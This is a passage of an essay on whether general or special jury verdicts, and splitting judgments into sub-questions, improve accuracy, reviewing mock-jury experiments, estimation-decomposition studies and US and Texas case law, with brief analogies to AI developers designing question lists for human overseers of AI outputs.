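| General verdict (22 juries) | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Special verdict with reasons (27 juries) | 2 | 25 | Not possible |

The employer escaped liability in 92.6% of juries that used the special verdict and 40.9% of those that used the general verdict. Before deliberation, the two groups were much closer, with 48% of jurors in the special-verdict group and 43% in the general-verdict group favouring the employer.

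However, the comparison exaggerates the effect. Juries with the general verdict had to agree unanimously within 30 minutes, and eight of the 22 failed to. Juries with the special verdict could answer by majority, so they could not deadlock. Among the juries that reached a verdict, the employer escaped liability in 64% with the general form and 93% with the special one. If all eight deadlocked juries had eventually sided with the employer, the 64% would have been 77%, and with so few juries, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

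The researchers left out the deadlocked juries, and even then the result is borderline. They estimated that the odds of the employer being found liable were 0.15 times as high with the special verdict. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.01 to 1.13. That range includes 1, which would mean the form made no difference, although the significance test gave a probability of 0.04, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. The finding is more believable because the first experiment found an effect in the same direction with more independent decisions. The size of the effect on real juries remains very uncertain.

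It is also unclear which part of the procedure was responsible. Unlike the others, juries with the special verdict answered separate questions, wrote reasons and could decide by majority. The first experiment suggests that writing reasons has little effect by itself, but its participants worked alone. A jury that has to cite evidence for every answer may become more demanding, even if an individual would not.

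The opening question seems to have decided most of the cases. Seventeen of the 27 juries answered that the maid had not proved that her employer made a defamatory statement about her, and the form's instructions were to skip the remaining questions after that answer. So the maid's low number of wins was due more to the opening question than to the length of the list. A layperson might take the legal term in that question, "defamatory", to mean "false", "malicious" or "rude". The comprehension research supports questions that state the facts of the case. Such a question might have been whether the employer told the manager of the country club that he suspected the maid of theft, with the judge left to decide whether saying so was defamatory.

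The way the researchers presented the dispute also had a large effect on the outcome. In the first experiment, 66% of participants found for the maid. In the second, only 32% favoured her before deliberating, although another 22% were unsure.

### Which verdicts were better?

The study cannot show which form gave more correct verdicts, because the case had no correct answer. The researchers describe the case as ambiguous and suggest that each side might have been expected to win about half the time. They conclude that special verdicts may be unfair to plaintiffs.

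Judging verdicts by how close they come to an even split gives inconsistent results. In the first experiment, the maid won 38% of the time with the special verdict and about 76% of the time without it, so the special verdict came closer. In the second, she won 7% of the time with the special verdict and 36% with the general verdict, so the general verdict came closer.

An even split is a doubtful target anyway. The maid had to show that her claims were more likely true than not, so a juror who thought the evidence on malice was exactly balanced should have found against her. If every juror thought so, she should have lost every time. Flipping a coin would also produce an even split, so an even split doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate.

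*Diverging Decisions?* offers another explanation for the results. People giving a general verdict may have interpreted the evidence to fit the conclusion they already favoured, while people answering separate questions could not do this as easily because they probably did not realise which verdict their answers would produce. Wiggins and Breckler had likewise argued that special verdicts are more likely to be biased against one side when jurors do not know the legal consequences of their answers. But an attentive juror could have worked out those consequences from the form's instructions about damages. The paper recommends asking future participants what verdict they believe they have given, which would be an easy and useful way to check whether they understood the effect of their answers.

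The experiments also tested for racial and ethnic bias. Such a test can reveal errors even when the right verdict is unknown, because verdicts should stay the same if only the plaintiff's name and photograph change. The plaintiff, a maid, was called either Latoya Jackson or Jennifer Becker in the first experiment, and either Ana Velasquez or Jennifer Becker in the second. Neither change significantly affected who won, so there was no measurable bias in the verdicts for the special verdict to reduce. The first experiment was a weak test, since 44% of participants could not correctly state the maid's race afterwards.

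Jurors in the second experiment were more confident in their group's decision when they had used the special verdict. The difference was moderate, at 0.43 standard deviations on a scale that combined confidence in the verdict, agreement with it and belief that the trial was fair. This may be partly because more than a third of the juries with the general verdict failed to reach one, which left their members with little to feel confident about. Nobody could show that the special verdicts were more accurate. An AI developer who surveyed its overseers after introducing a question list could easily mistake a similar increase in confidence for an increase in accuracy.

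### Criminal cases

American courts worry that special verdicts would harm criminal defendants, partly because a list that makes jurors confirm each element of the crime might discourage nullification. A jury nullifies when it acquits out of mercy or disagreement with the law even though the prosecution has proved its case. Sood (2021), in *What's So Special About General Verdicts?*, pointed out that the general verdict may also enable the opposite error, in which jurors convict without noticing that the prosecution left one element unproved. She called for experiments to test the courts' assumptions.

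Sood's later survey of more than 1,600 people found that few shared the courts' view. On average, most groups, including criminal defence lawyers and jury-eligible members of the public, supported special verdicts in criminal trials and expected them to help defendants. Only prosecutors and judges preferred general verdicts, and even they did not expect special verdicts to disadvantage defendants.

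Opinion about civil cases is less settled. According to *Diverging Decisions?*, 65% of plaintiffs' lawyers and 59% of defence lawyers told Sood that the effect depends on the case, while those who took a view said that special verdicts generally favour the defence. The legal scholar Lombardero has argued the opposite, reasoning that a list stops jurors from rejecting a complicated claim as a whole. Practitioners' expectations are useful, but most of them only predict who would win. A form that produces more acquittals is an improvement only if enough of the additional people acquitted should have been acquitted.

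Sood later ran the experiments and published them as *Verdict Format on Trial* (Vanderbilt Law Review, 2026). In a mock criminal case, some participants gave a general verdict. Others used what Sood calls a special verdict, working through a sequence of questions before giving their own verdict.

*Diverging Decisions?* reports that in its first experiment, participants given the questions acquitted more often but understood the law no better. This looks like a shift towards answering no. It does not prove that the extra acquittals were mistakes, since a list could make jurors check an element they would otherwise have missed, even if it taught them nothing about the law. But the usual argument for question lists is that they improve verdicts by improving understanding, and here the verdicts changed although understanding did not improve.

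The second experiment involved a mercy killing, where jurors might acquit out of sympathy. Participants were more likely to convict the defendant of a lesser crime when they gave a general verdict than when they used the questions. This difference appeared when the defendant was a White or Black Christian, but not when he was a Muslim. *Diverging Decisions?* takes both experiments as a sign that special verdicts may lead to greater leniency, but only for some defendants.

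The religion result is the more troubling one. A defendant's religion should not affect whether he is guilty of a mercy killing. If verdicts had ignored religion under both forms, changing the form would have affected Christian and Muslim defendants equally. It did not, so religion must have influenced the verdicts under at least one of the forms. If the questions did make verdicts more lenient, they did so only for Christian defendants, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that breaking a decision into steps will keep prejudice out of it.

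### The judge as a yardstick

In real trials, researchers usually compare juries' verdicts with the judge's. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) describes the best-known comparison, Kalven and Zeisel's 1966 study of about 3,500 trials. The judge and jury favoured the same verdict in 78% of them, and juries were more lenient than judges.

The rate at which judges and juries agree limits how accurate they can be on average. If a trial has only two possible outcomes and the judge and jury disagree, one of them is wrong. At 78% agreement, there are at least 22 errors in the 200 decisions made over 100 trials, so average accuracy can't be higher than 89%. It could be much lower, because a judge and a jury who believe the same lying witness will agree and both be wrong.

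Disagreement also doesn't show that the jury was wrong. Judges have more experience and a better grasp of the law, but they may also know things the jury never heard, such as evidence they had excluded. And the juries that Kalven and Zeisel found to be more lenient than judges may simply have required more proof to convict. A judge and a jury could read the evidence the same way, both think the defendant is probably guilty, and still disagree about the verdict. A verdict form that made juries less demanding could therefore raise their agreement with judges without making them better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

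Trood, Spivak and Ogloff measured agreement between judge and jury in the 86 New Zealand and Australian trials from the field study of comprehension. They expected more agreement in New Zealand, where jurors had fact-based instructions, especially when the verdict was guilty. After adjusting for differences in the trials and jurors, they found no increase in agreement.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether question trails make real verdicts more correct. The result is disappointing, but it is weak evidence against a modest benefit. If judge-jury agreement in the Australian trials was near the 78% that Kalven and Zeisel found, a simple comparison of 86 trials would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise of ten percentage points, which would matter a great deal to defendants.

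More encouragingly, Trood and colleagues also found that juries agreed with the judge more often when their members gave higher ratings to their own understanding of the instructions. The researchers suggest that jurors who understand and follow the instructions also tend to apply the law accurately. But jurors often misjudge their own understanding, and a clear-cut case could produce both high ratings and agreement, because jurors would find the instructions easy and the judge and jury would both reach the obvious verdict. The adjustments may not have fully ruled this out. The New Zealand jurors also gave higher ratings without agreeing with the judge more often overall, which is what one would expect if the ratings mostly reflected how jurors felt.

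Question trails make agreement with the judge an even less reliable measure of accuracy, because the judge writes the questions. Suppose a judge misunderstands the law of self-defence and leaves out a question about whether the defendant believed he was in danger. The jury answers the questions it was given, reaches the verdict the judge would have reached, and is counted as correct. An AI developer would face the same problem if one expert wrote the questions for overseers and also supplied the verdicts used to score them.

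Unlike courts, AI developers can give overseers a mixture of sound outputs and outputs with planted errors, then count both the errors they catch and the sound outputs they wrongly reject. With both counts, a developer can tell whether a question list has helped overseers distinguish sound outputs from flawed ones or has only made them reject more outputs.

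## When parts are easier to judge than the whole, and when they are harder

The argument for question lists depends on people answering the smaller questions more accurately than the whole one. Verdict studies can hardly test this, because nobody knows the right answers. Psychologists have tested it by having people estimate figures that can be checked in an almanac, or do clerical tasks with one correct result. Splitting the task often helped, sometimes enormously, but on some questions it made people much less accurate. Research on how jurors think also gives some reason to expect problems with question lists.

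### Jurors think in stories

The leading account of how jurors reach a general verdict is the story model, which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in the 1980s. *What's the story* (Hastie, 2008) describes three steps. A juror builds a narrative that seems credible from the evidence, filling the gaps with guesses about causes and motives. The juror also learns what each possible verdict requires, and picks the verdict that best fits the narrative.

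Several experiments support this account. When mock jurors summarised the evidence, they told it as a story rather than listing points for and against. Jurors who reached different verdicts told different stories. In a memory test, jurors were more likely to "recognise" sentences from the story behind their own verdict than sentences from the stories they had rejected.

According to *Diverging Decisions?*, Pennington and Hastie also gave some mock jurors the evidence in the order the events had happened and gave others the evidence issue by issue. Jurors who received it in story order made decisions more in line with the evidence and felt more confident about them. A special verdict also takes the issues one at a time, so it might make decisions worse by drawing jurors' attention away from the overall story.

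The maid's lawsuit shows how this could happen. Her employer may have made an honest mistake if he spoke to the country club manager before the jewelry turned up, but it looks like malice if he spoke afterwards. A juror who considers only what he said can't tell which it was.

But jurors with a special verdict form have already heard the whole case. The form separates the questions but not the evidence, so the experiment is only indirect evidence against such forms. The experiment also shows that a good story can sway people whether or not it is true. In a version Hastie describes, each side's evidence came either in story order or in the order witnesses gave it at the original trial. The evidence was the same each time, but mock jurors were most likely to convict when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, and least likely when only the defence's was.

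Jurors who reason through a story can also overlook things they were asked to judge. Hastie and his colleagues asked twenty college students to think aloud while deciding whether a large company should pay punitive damages. The judge's instructions set out five legal elements, such as whether the company had knowingly run a grave risk and whether its conduct was a gross deviation from ordinary care. Fifteen students relied mainly on a narrative, and only three organised their thinking around the legal elements. Only one student fully considered all five. Some mock jurors added their own standards, reasoning that a greedy company must be reckless.

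Twenty students is a small sample, but the result fits the maid's case, where many people giving a general verdict seem to have skipped the question of malice. A list would at least make them consider it.

### How a favoured conclusion changes the answers

Looking at each question may not be enough if people have already made up their minds. *Diverging Decisions?* summarises the legal scholar Dan Simon's theory of coherence-based reasoning, in which the facts lead a person towards a conclusion and the conclusion then changes how the person sees the facts. As the person starts to favour one option, the evidence for it looks stronger and the evidence against it weaker, until the choice seems obvious.

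Carlson and Russo found something similar in 2001. In both civil and criminal cases, their mock jurors distorted new evidence to fit what they already believed, even after the judge's instructions had warned them not to. The more confident jurors were in the verdict they currently favored, the more they distorted the evidence. Other experiments suggest that ambiguous information is the easiest to distort.

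Suppose the hospital manager finds the opening of the drug trial summary clear and sensible. The manager then gives the summary the benefit of the doubt when it is vague about which patients took part, and again on the question about the trial's main result. The form now shows two separate approvals, but both result from the same good first impression.

A manager can miss both flaws in a summary much more often when the misses share a cause. Suppose each flaw is covered by its own question, and the manager misses each one 30% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, the manager misses both 9% of the time. If the same first impression causes both misses, that rises to 30%, and the second question doesn't improve the chance of catching at least one flaw.

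Burd and Hans note that, according to some studies, people decide first and reason afterwards. They conclude that making juries give reasons may do little or nothing to improve decisions, and that structuring verdicts could do harm by complicating the job. They would keep general verdicts until research shows that the alternatives are mostly beneficial. Their argument is stronger against written reasons than against questions, because reasons often come after the decision and questions can come before it. Jurors usually get the verdict form at the end of a trial, when many will already be leaning one way, but an overseer could read the questions before opening the AI system's output.

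### Scoring the parts first

Job interviews suggest that the timing of a judgment matters. Interviewers form an impression of a candidate quickly and revise it slowly, according to *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, *MIT Sloan Management Review*, 2019). An interviewer who has decided that a candidate is an extrovert tends to ask questions that confirm it.

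In the Israeli Army in 1956, interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' performance poorly. Kahneman replaced them with separate scores for six traits, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive judgment from an unstructured interview. An intuitive judgment made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

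According to the article, dozens of studies have shown conclusively that structured interviews lead to more accurate hiring decisions, but the article doesn't give the size of the improvement. In one respect this evidence is better than any from juries, because researchers can check interviewers' judgments against how recruits later perform in the job.

Some of the benefit of structured interviews may not carry over to overseers. Choosing the questions in advance also controls what an interviewer learns from candidates, whereas an overseer usually reads finished work, and a list of questions doesn't improve the information in it. Ordinary interviewers can also understand traits such as punctuality, but they couldn't understand some questions about an AI system's work.

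Kahneman and his co-authors recommend a similar procedure for business decisions such as buying another company. Executives would choose a handful of assessments in advance, score each one on its own evidence, and put off any discussion of the overall decision until they could see all the scores. The exception is a fact that settles the matter, such as accounting fraud. A venture capital firm that adopted the procedure thought it had improved several investments, but Kahneman and his co-authors say measuring the effects would take years.

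They also warn about the halo effect, in which one good quality makes everything else look better. An investor who has just seen an impressive product demonstration may give the management team a higher score. Separate boxes on a form would not have been enough to prevent this, so the firm also tried to gather the evidence for each score separately.

### Estimating a number in pieces

The clearest tests of splitting use questions with numerical answers. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton School about quantities such as US tobacco production in 1969. About half of the students estimated each quantity directly. The others answered a series of smaller questions, and the researchers calculated an estimate from their answers.

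The researchers scored each estimate by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true figure divided by the smaller. A perfect estimate has a ratio of 1. If the true figure is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both have a ratio of 5.

One question asked how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Someone with no idea might say 5 million. The true figure was 51 million, so the error ratio is 10.2, the median for one of the groups that answered directly. The split version asked six questions. The answers here are invented, but plausible for a student at the time.

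| Question | Answer | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| How many people lived in the US? | 200 million | 200 million people |
| How many people were in the average family? | 4 | 50 million families |
| What percentage of families owned a camera? | 80% | 40 million families |
| What percentage of those owned a Polaroid? | 25% | 10 million owners |
| How many packs did each owner use in the year? | 6 | 60 million packs |
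| What percentage of the film was colour? | 70% | 42 million packs |

The final estimate is off by a factor of only 1.2. Real students did less well, but splitting still helped them. In the three groups tested, the median error ratio on this question fell from 21.1 to 2.1, from 10.2 to 7.0 and from 5.1 to 2.7.

Across all the questions and groups, split estimates were significantly more accurate than direct ones in nine of thirteen comparisons and slightly less accurate in one. Splitting was especially good at preventing very large errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split ones.

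Splitting a question into parts generally helped most on the questions that students found hardest. The hardest asked how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia's high schools had sent to a radio station in a contest to win a rock concert. The answer was 66.5 million. In one group, splitting reduced the median error from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which was still too inaccurate to be useful.

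### When splitting made estimates worse

Armstrong and his colleagues expected errors in the parts to offset one another, and sometimes they do. But when the parts are multiplied, errors in the same direction compound. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) point out in *Judgmental Decomposition* that if two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. If four parts are all 20% too high, the product is more than double the true figure. If two of the four are 20% too high and two are 20% too low, the product is only 8% too low.

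MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed a 1988 study by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, which had found that splitting questions into parts improved accuracy, and found that the benefit depended on the question. On six questions with large and uncertain answers, such as how much gasoline Americans used, the typical error ratio fell from 99.3 to 3.0 with splitting. On five questions with smaller answers that people broadly agreed about, such as the number of physicians or marriages, the ratio rose from 1.8 to 2.3. The dividing line between the two groups was somewhat arbitrary, and MacGregor and Armstrong drew it when they already had the data.

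They then ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in a university newspaper. Some estimated the quantities directly and others estimated the parts.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True figure | Error ratio, whole | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
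| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

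Splitting the question into parts improved five of the six estimates of large quantities, three of them significantly. The median improvement was about fourfold, calculated by dividing one error ratio by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong report roughly a 20-fold improvement because they subtract the ratios instead.

Among the four smaller quantities, splitting the question improved estimates for the coin but made them much worse for the Argentine immigrants. The true number of immigrants was 2,800, but a quarter of the people who estimated the parts arrived at a figure above roughly 550,000. One of the parts was the population of the United States, so a small answer now depended on a very large number, and the median estimate of that number was wrong by a factor of about two. People also disagreed as much about each part as about the whole, so the parts were no easier to estimate.

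The wheat question was different because, although the total was hard to imagine, people's estimates varied less for the parts than for the total. Splitting a question helps when people know more about the parts than about the whole. To predict when it will help, comparing how much the estimates vary seems better than looking at the size of the answer.

Splitting the questions mostly helped people avoid absurd answers. Across all ten questions, 9.0% of the split estimates came within 10% of the truth, compared with 10.9% of the direct estimates. If the same is true of overseers, a list may help them notice badly wrong outputs without helping them judge close cases.

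People who estimated the parts were also somewhat less confident. They thought 32.6% of their answers were within 10% of the truth, while people who estimated directly thought 38.9% of theirs were. Both groups were far too confident. Jurors, by contrast, felt more confident after using a special verdict. Perhaps working through the parts of a numerical question makes people notice how little they know.

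### From estimates to judgments

Overseers usually have to decide whether something is true or good enough, and there is less evidence about splitting these judgments into parts than about splitting estimates of quantities. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports two experiments on probability judgments. To judge how likely it is that a city has more than a million people, for example, someone could first judge how likely the city is to be a capital, and then how likely it is to have more than a million people if it is a capital and if it isn't. A formula combines the three answers. Graduate business students judged 32 general-knowledge questions more accurately this way than directly, and their answers were more consistent when they repeated the questionnaire.

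*Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic, 1989) reports an experiment closer to an overseer's job. Participants received an answer to an estimation problem and had to evaluate it by breaking the problem down themselves. The results suggest that people can learn to construct complete and useful breakdowns, but that a wrong fact in one part can seriously bias the result. Non-experts are more likely than experts to get facts about the work wrong and less likely to notice.

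It may also matter who splits the question. In the 1975 study, two of the researchers and another professor wrote the smaller questions, choosing parts that people would have fairly good information about. The researchers also compared 11 students who made their own breakdowns with 11 who used a ready-made one. The students who made their own gave worse estimates, but the difference was not significant, and 22 people is too few to settle the question.

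The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research by Lawrence and colleagues. They found that few researchers had compared forecasts split into smaller judgments with a control group's holistic forecasts. Two studies of sales-like data had positive results, but the reviewers wrote that many proposals for splitting relied on "an act of faith". They added that splitting can reduce accuracy when the smaller judgments are less familiar or more complex than the whole, or when there are so many that people get tired.

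More recently, *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues, 2026) tested groups. The 240 participants answered estimation questions in online chats of four people each. The researchers told half of the groups to break each problem into parts and the other half to combine their initial guesses. The groups that broke problems into parts were more accurate, by a modest 0.26 standard deviations.

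In an earlier study by the same researchers, one group estimated the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. They compared it to a 20-storey building with 15 steps per floor, which makes 300. Someone thought that was too many, so they settled on 250. The true number is 206. The group used the parts to get a first answer and then corrected it with an overall impression, much as Kahneman's interviewers did when they made a final judgment after scoring the traits.

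A further experiment with 160 people compared groups and individuals who had all been told to split the problems. Both improved on the questions they worked through, but the groups improved much more. This is encouraging for juries, because jurors can correct each other's factual mistakes. The evidence for someone working alone is weaker, because Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had no comparison group of individuals who spent the same time thinking about the whole question. The individuals' improvement could have come simply from giving the question more thought.

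### Small tasks for crowd workers

Splitting a task into steps can also help people who know how to do it but make careless mistakes. For *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues recruited 110 online workers and had each one add up a receipt, sort seven lines of numbers, or transcribe half a minute of speech. Each worker did the job both as a whole and in small steps. In the whole version of the sorting job, workers arranged all seven lines by how many odd numbers they contained. In the step version, they saw two lines at a time and chose the one with more odd numbers.

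Workers made fewer errors on all three jobs when the work was split into small steps. For receipts added up without interruption, the modeled error rate was about 10% for the whole task and 5% for the steps. The steps took longer overall, mainly in arithmetic and sorting, but 77% of the workers preferred them. The researchers suggest that the extra work reduced how much people had to do in their heads, as when workers entered a running total after every item on the receipt.

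These tasks were ideal for splitting into steps, because anyone can count odd numbers and a computer can turn the comparisons into a correct ranking. Cheng and colleagues point out that many complex tasks lack such an obvious structure, and that sorting only three lines might be no easier in steps. Their experiment gives good reason to expect that steps would help a hospital manager make fewer mistakes when matching figures, but little reason to expect that they would help the manager decide what a drug trial proves.

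### What makes a part easier

A part is easier to judge than the whole only if people can understand it without the rest. Cheng and colleagues cut the speech at natural pauses, so each piece still made sense. A teacher can check an essay's spelling one sentence at a time, but can't tell whether a paragraph belongs without knowing the argument around it. In the drug-trial summary, people can check each figure separately, but whether the main result supports the conclusion may depend on who took part and how the trial ended, so someone who sees only the result could easily get this wrong.

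The person answering also needs the knowledge that the part requires, which the developer can sometimes supply. MacGregor and Armstrong note that Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer*, told participants the US population, which removed a source of error that had affected MacGregor and Armstrong's own experiment. Similarly, the developer might give the hospital manager a list of the trial's serious side effects, but supplying enough statistics to judge the trial's conclusion would be much harder.

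Finally, a mistake on one part shouldn't make mistakes on the others more likely. This can happen when several answers rely on the same wrong fact, or when an early impression influences all of them. Giving overseers the questions in advance and having them record each answer before moving on may reduce the influence of early impressions. It won't correct a wrong fact, because someone who misunderstands what a control group is will still misunderstand it on the next question.

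Before splitting an estimate, MacGregor and Armstrong suggest asking some people about the whole and the parts, and not splitting if they agree more closely about the whole. This takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the right answer, but people who share a misconception can agree closely and all be wrong. A developer who plants errors can compare how often overseers are right about each part and about the whole. The developer could also put a flaw in one part and see whether overseers change their answers about the parts that are still sound. If they do, their answers are less independent than they appear on the form.

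## Inconsistent answers, what they reveal and what they cost

A jury that answers twenty questions instead of just saying "liable" can contradict itself in many ways, and the losing side's lawyers will look for a contradiction on the form. An AI developer might welcome a contradiction as an easy way to detect that an overseer has made a mistake.

A jury's answers sometimes contradict each other, as when it finds that a company was negligent but had no reason to expect any harm. They can also contradict the jury's verdict. In *Arnold v. Panhandle and Santa Fe Railway Co.*, a 1957 U.S. Supreme Court case, a Texas jury had returned a general verdict for an injured worker but answered the written questions in the railway's favour. One justice thought the verdict and the answers were wholly inconsistent, but the Court reconciled them.

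Answers can also be missing because jurors misread the instructions. Juries in the maid's lawsuit were supposed to stop if they answered no to the first question, but *Diverging Decisions?* reports that two juries, ten jurors in all, answered only the first and fourth. If they answered yes to the first, they skipped the findings on injury and malice that the maid needed to win, and if they answered no, they should not have gone on to the fourth.

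Other juries made a similar mistake. Only ten of the 27 said yes to the first question, yet 12 answered the second and third, so at least two more juries carried on when they should have stopped. In total, at least four of the 27 juries failed to follow a one-sentence instruction, even though a research assistant was on the call. This kind of error is the easiest to prevent, because software can hide questions that don't apply and reject forms with blanks.

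### What civil courts do about a conflict

Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the judge to approve the matching judgment when a jury's verdict and written answers are all consistent. If the answers agree with each other but not with the verdict, the judge may follow the answers instead of the verdict, send the jury back to reconsider, or order a new trial. If the answers conflict with each other as well as with the verdict, the judge must either send the jury back or order a new trial.

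The option to follow a jury's answers over its verdict rests on the assumption that specific findings are a better guide than a general conclusion. AI developers make the same assumption when they trust the answers to sub-questions over an overall rating.

A special verdict gives the judge only the jury's answers to specific questions. The leading case on what to do when those answers conflict is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gallick v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.* (1963). In August 1954, an insect bit Gallick, a railway foreman, while he was working in Cleveland near a stagnant pool that contained dead rats and pigeons. The bite became infected, and he eventually lost both legs. In answering 23 questions, the jury found that the railway had been negligent in letting the pool accumulate and that this had caused his injuries. But it answered no to question 20, which asked whether the railway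 had any reason to expect that the pool would or might probably lead to "a mishap or an injury". A company is legally negligent only if it should have foreseen some harm, so this answer seems to conflict with the finding of negligence.

The majority let Gallick keep his damages, holding that judges must try to reconcile a jury's answers before discarding them. It suggested two ways to reconcile these. The jurors might have thought that the railway should have foreseen an insect bite but not an injury, since the trial judge had spoken of the two separately. Or they might have meant only that the railway had no specific warning, since nobody had reported a similar incident at the pool.

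Three of the nine justices thought the answers could not be reconciled. Justices Stewart and Goldberg pointed out that nothing on the form showed that the answer to question 20 was the mistaken one, so the Court could just as easily have reinterpreted the finding of negligence and ruled for the railway. The jury had also failed to agree on whether Gallick's workplace was reasonably safe, which fitted the railway's case better than his. Stewart and Goldberg wanted a new trial.

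The dissenters seem right that a contradiction doesn't show which answer to change. It proves only that at least one answer is wrong or that the jury understood a question differently from the judge. Still, courts usually try to reconcile the answers. In 1980, the Texas Supreme Court held that a court may not strike down conflicting answers if there is any reasonable basis for reconciling them.

Jurors can explain inconsistent answers only until the judge sends them home, so courts penalise lawyers who wait. In the Fifth Circuit's *Employers Casualty Company v. Dupaquier* (1964), the insurance company didn't ask the judge to send the jury back when it had the chance, so it could not complain when the judge reconciled the answers himself.

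Ford lost a similar argument in a 2002 appeal, reproduced in Prison Legal News' *Jury Verdicts Explained*. Kathleen Jarvis said that her six-day-old Ford van had shot forward without her touching the accelerator. The jury found that the cruise control was not "designed in a defective manner", but also that Ford had been negligent in designing it. It put 65% of the fault on Ford and 35% on Jarvis. Ford argued that it could not have been negligent in designing something that had no defect. The appeals court held that Ford should have objected to the instructions and the form before the jury retired, and reinstated Jarvis's award. The rule stops lawyers from saving a known problem for an appeal, but in this case it also left the apparent contradiction in the verdict.

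### Why criminal courts leave contradictions alone

Criminal juries can contradict themselves even without written questions, because they often return verdicts on several charges. In *Dunn v. United States* (1932), a jury convicted a man of running a place where he kept liquor for sale, but acquitted him of possessing or selling the liquor. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand. It did the same in *United States v. Powell* (1984), where a jury had convicted a woman of using a telephone to further drug crimes but acquitted her of the crimes themselves. The Court reasoned that nobody could tell whether the jury had convicted her by mistake or acquitted her out of mercy. It also thought it would be unfair to let only the defendant benefit from the contradiction, since the prosecution can't appeal an acquittal.

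Compromise is another possible cause. Curci notes in *Twelve Angrier Men* that jurors under pressure to agree have traded some charges against others to avoid deadlock.

The protection for acquittals is very strong. In *McElrath v. Georgia* (2024), a young man with serious mental illnesses had killed his mother. The jury found him not guilty of malice murder by reason of insanity, but "guilty but mentally ill" of felony murder and aggravated assault for the same killing. Georgia's highest court decided that he could not have been both insane and sane, threw out both murder verdicts and allowed the state to try him again. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the acquittal was final and that judges may not speculate about the reasons for an acquittal, even when the jury's specific findings give them grounds to. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Alito added that the decision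 does not cover an inconsistent acquittal that the trial judge refuses to accept.

American courts also prefer not to ask criminal juries questions that might expose a contradiction. *Beyond “Guilty” or “Not Guilty”* describes the best-known example, *United States v. Spock*, in which the government accused five opponents of the military draft of conspiracy. The trial judge gave the jury ten written questions to answer after it had reached its verdict. Even though the questions came after the verdict, the appeals court overturned the convictions because it worried that a series of questions pushes jurors to convict. These rules protect defendants from the state, and a developer who wants to find an overseer's mistakes has no comparable reason to avoid questions that might expose them.

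### Eighty years of finely divided questions in Texas

Texas tried detailed questions in civil cases more widely than any other common-law jurisdiction. *Broad-Form Submission of Jury Questions and the Standard of Review* (Dorsaneo, 1993) traces the experiment to dissatisfaction with general verdicts. If one of the plaintiff's theories was legally unsound, courts overturned the whole verdict, because nobody could tell whether the jury had relied on that theory. In a 1923 Texas Supreme Court case, an injured man lost his award even though two of the three theories of negligence that the jury heard were sound.

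In 1913 the Texas legislature required judges to submit questions to juries "distinctly and separately", and the state's Supreme Court read this strictly. In a case it decided in 1922, Alexander Fox had died after trying to operate a defective elevator, and the trial judge had asked the jury one question about whether Fox's own carelessness had contributed. The court ruled that each careless act alleged against him needed its own question. In 1953 it rejected a single question about whether an oil derrick was defective, because the plaintiff had alleged more than twenty separate failings.

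Long lists of questions gave juries more chances to contradict themselves, and a contradiction could lead to a second trial. In a malpractice suit over the delivery of a baby, recorded on Leagle, the trial judge found that the first jury's answers conflicted, and the case went to a second jury. A judge's attempt to resolve a conflict could also get the judgment reversed. In a dispute over a worker's injury that reached the Texas Supreme Court (1945), the judge told the jurors that two of their answers seemed to conflict. They went back to the jury room and changed one from "We do not" to "We do". An intermediate court then reversed the judgment because the judge had told them aloud, and the rules required a written note.

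Contradictory answers were only part of the trouble. Walker (1975) complains in *Survey of Special Issue Submission in Texas* that appeals courts put every question "under a microscope" and reversed judgments when a trial judge had not divided the questions finely enough. Walker, a law professor who liked the old system, thought many of these reversals were hard to defend. The reversals reflect the judges' rules and provide very little evidence about whether jurors answered accurately.

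Texas abandoned narrow jury questions in stages. From 1973 trial judges could ask broad questions, such as whose negligence had caused a collision, and from 1988 they had to do so "whenever feasible". In 1990 the Texas Supreme Court approved a form whose only question was whether the trial court should end the legal relationship between a parent and a child. Sampson, writing about that decision, called the earlier system a failed experiment that had confused juries and led to too many retrials.

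Broad questions didn't eliminate conflicts. In a 2018 insurance case, a jury found that the insurer had complied with a homeowner's policy but had broken the state's insurance code in handling her claim, and awarded her damages. According to a separate opinion in the Texas Supreme Court, no judgment could rest on such answers. The court ordered a new trial. Broad questions also brought back the problem that had led to the experiment. In 2000 the court held that a new trial was necessary if one question covered several theories and the jury might have relied on an invalid one. According to a later dissent in that court, the majority replaced this rule with a case-by-case "gut-check".

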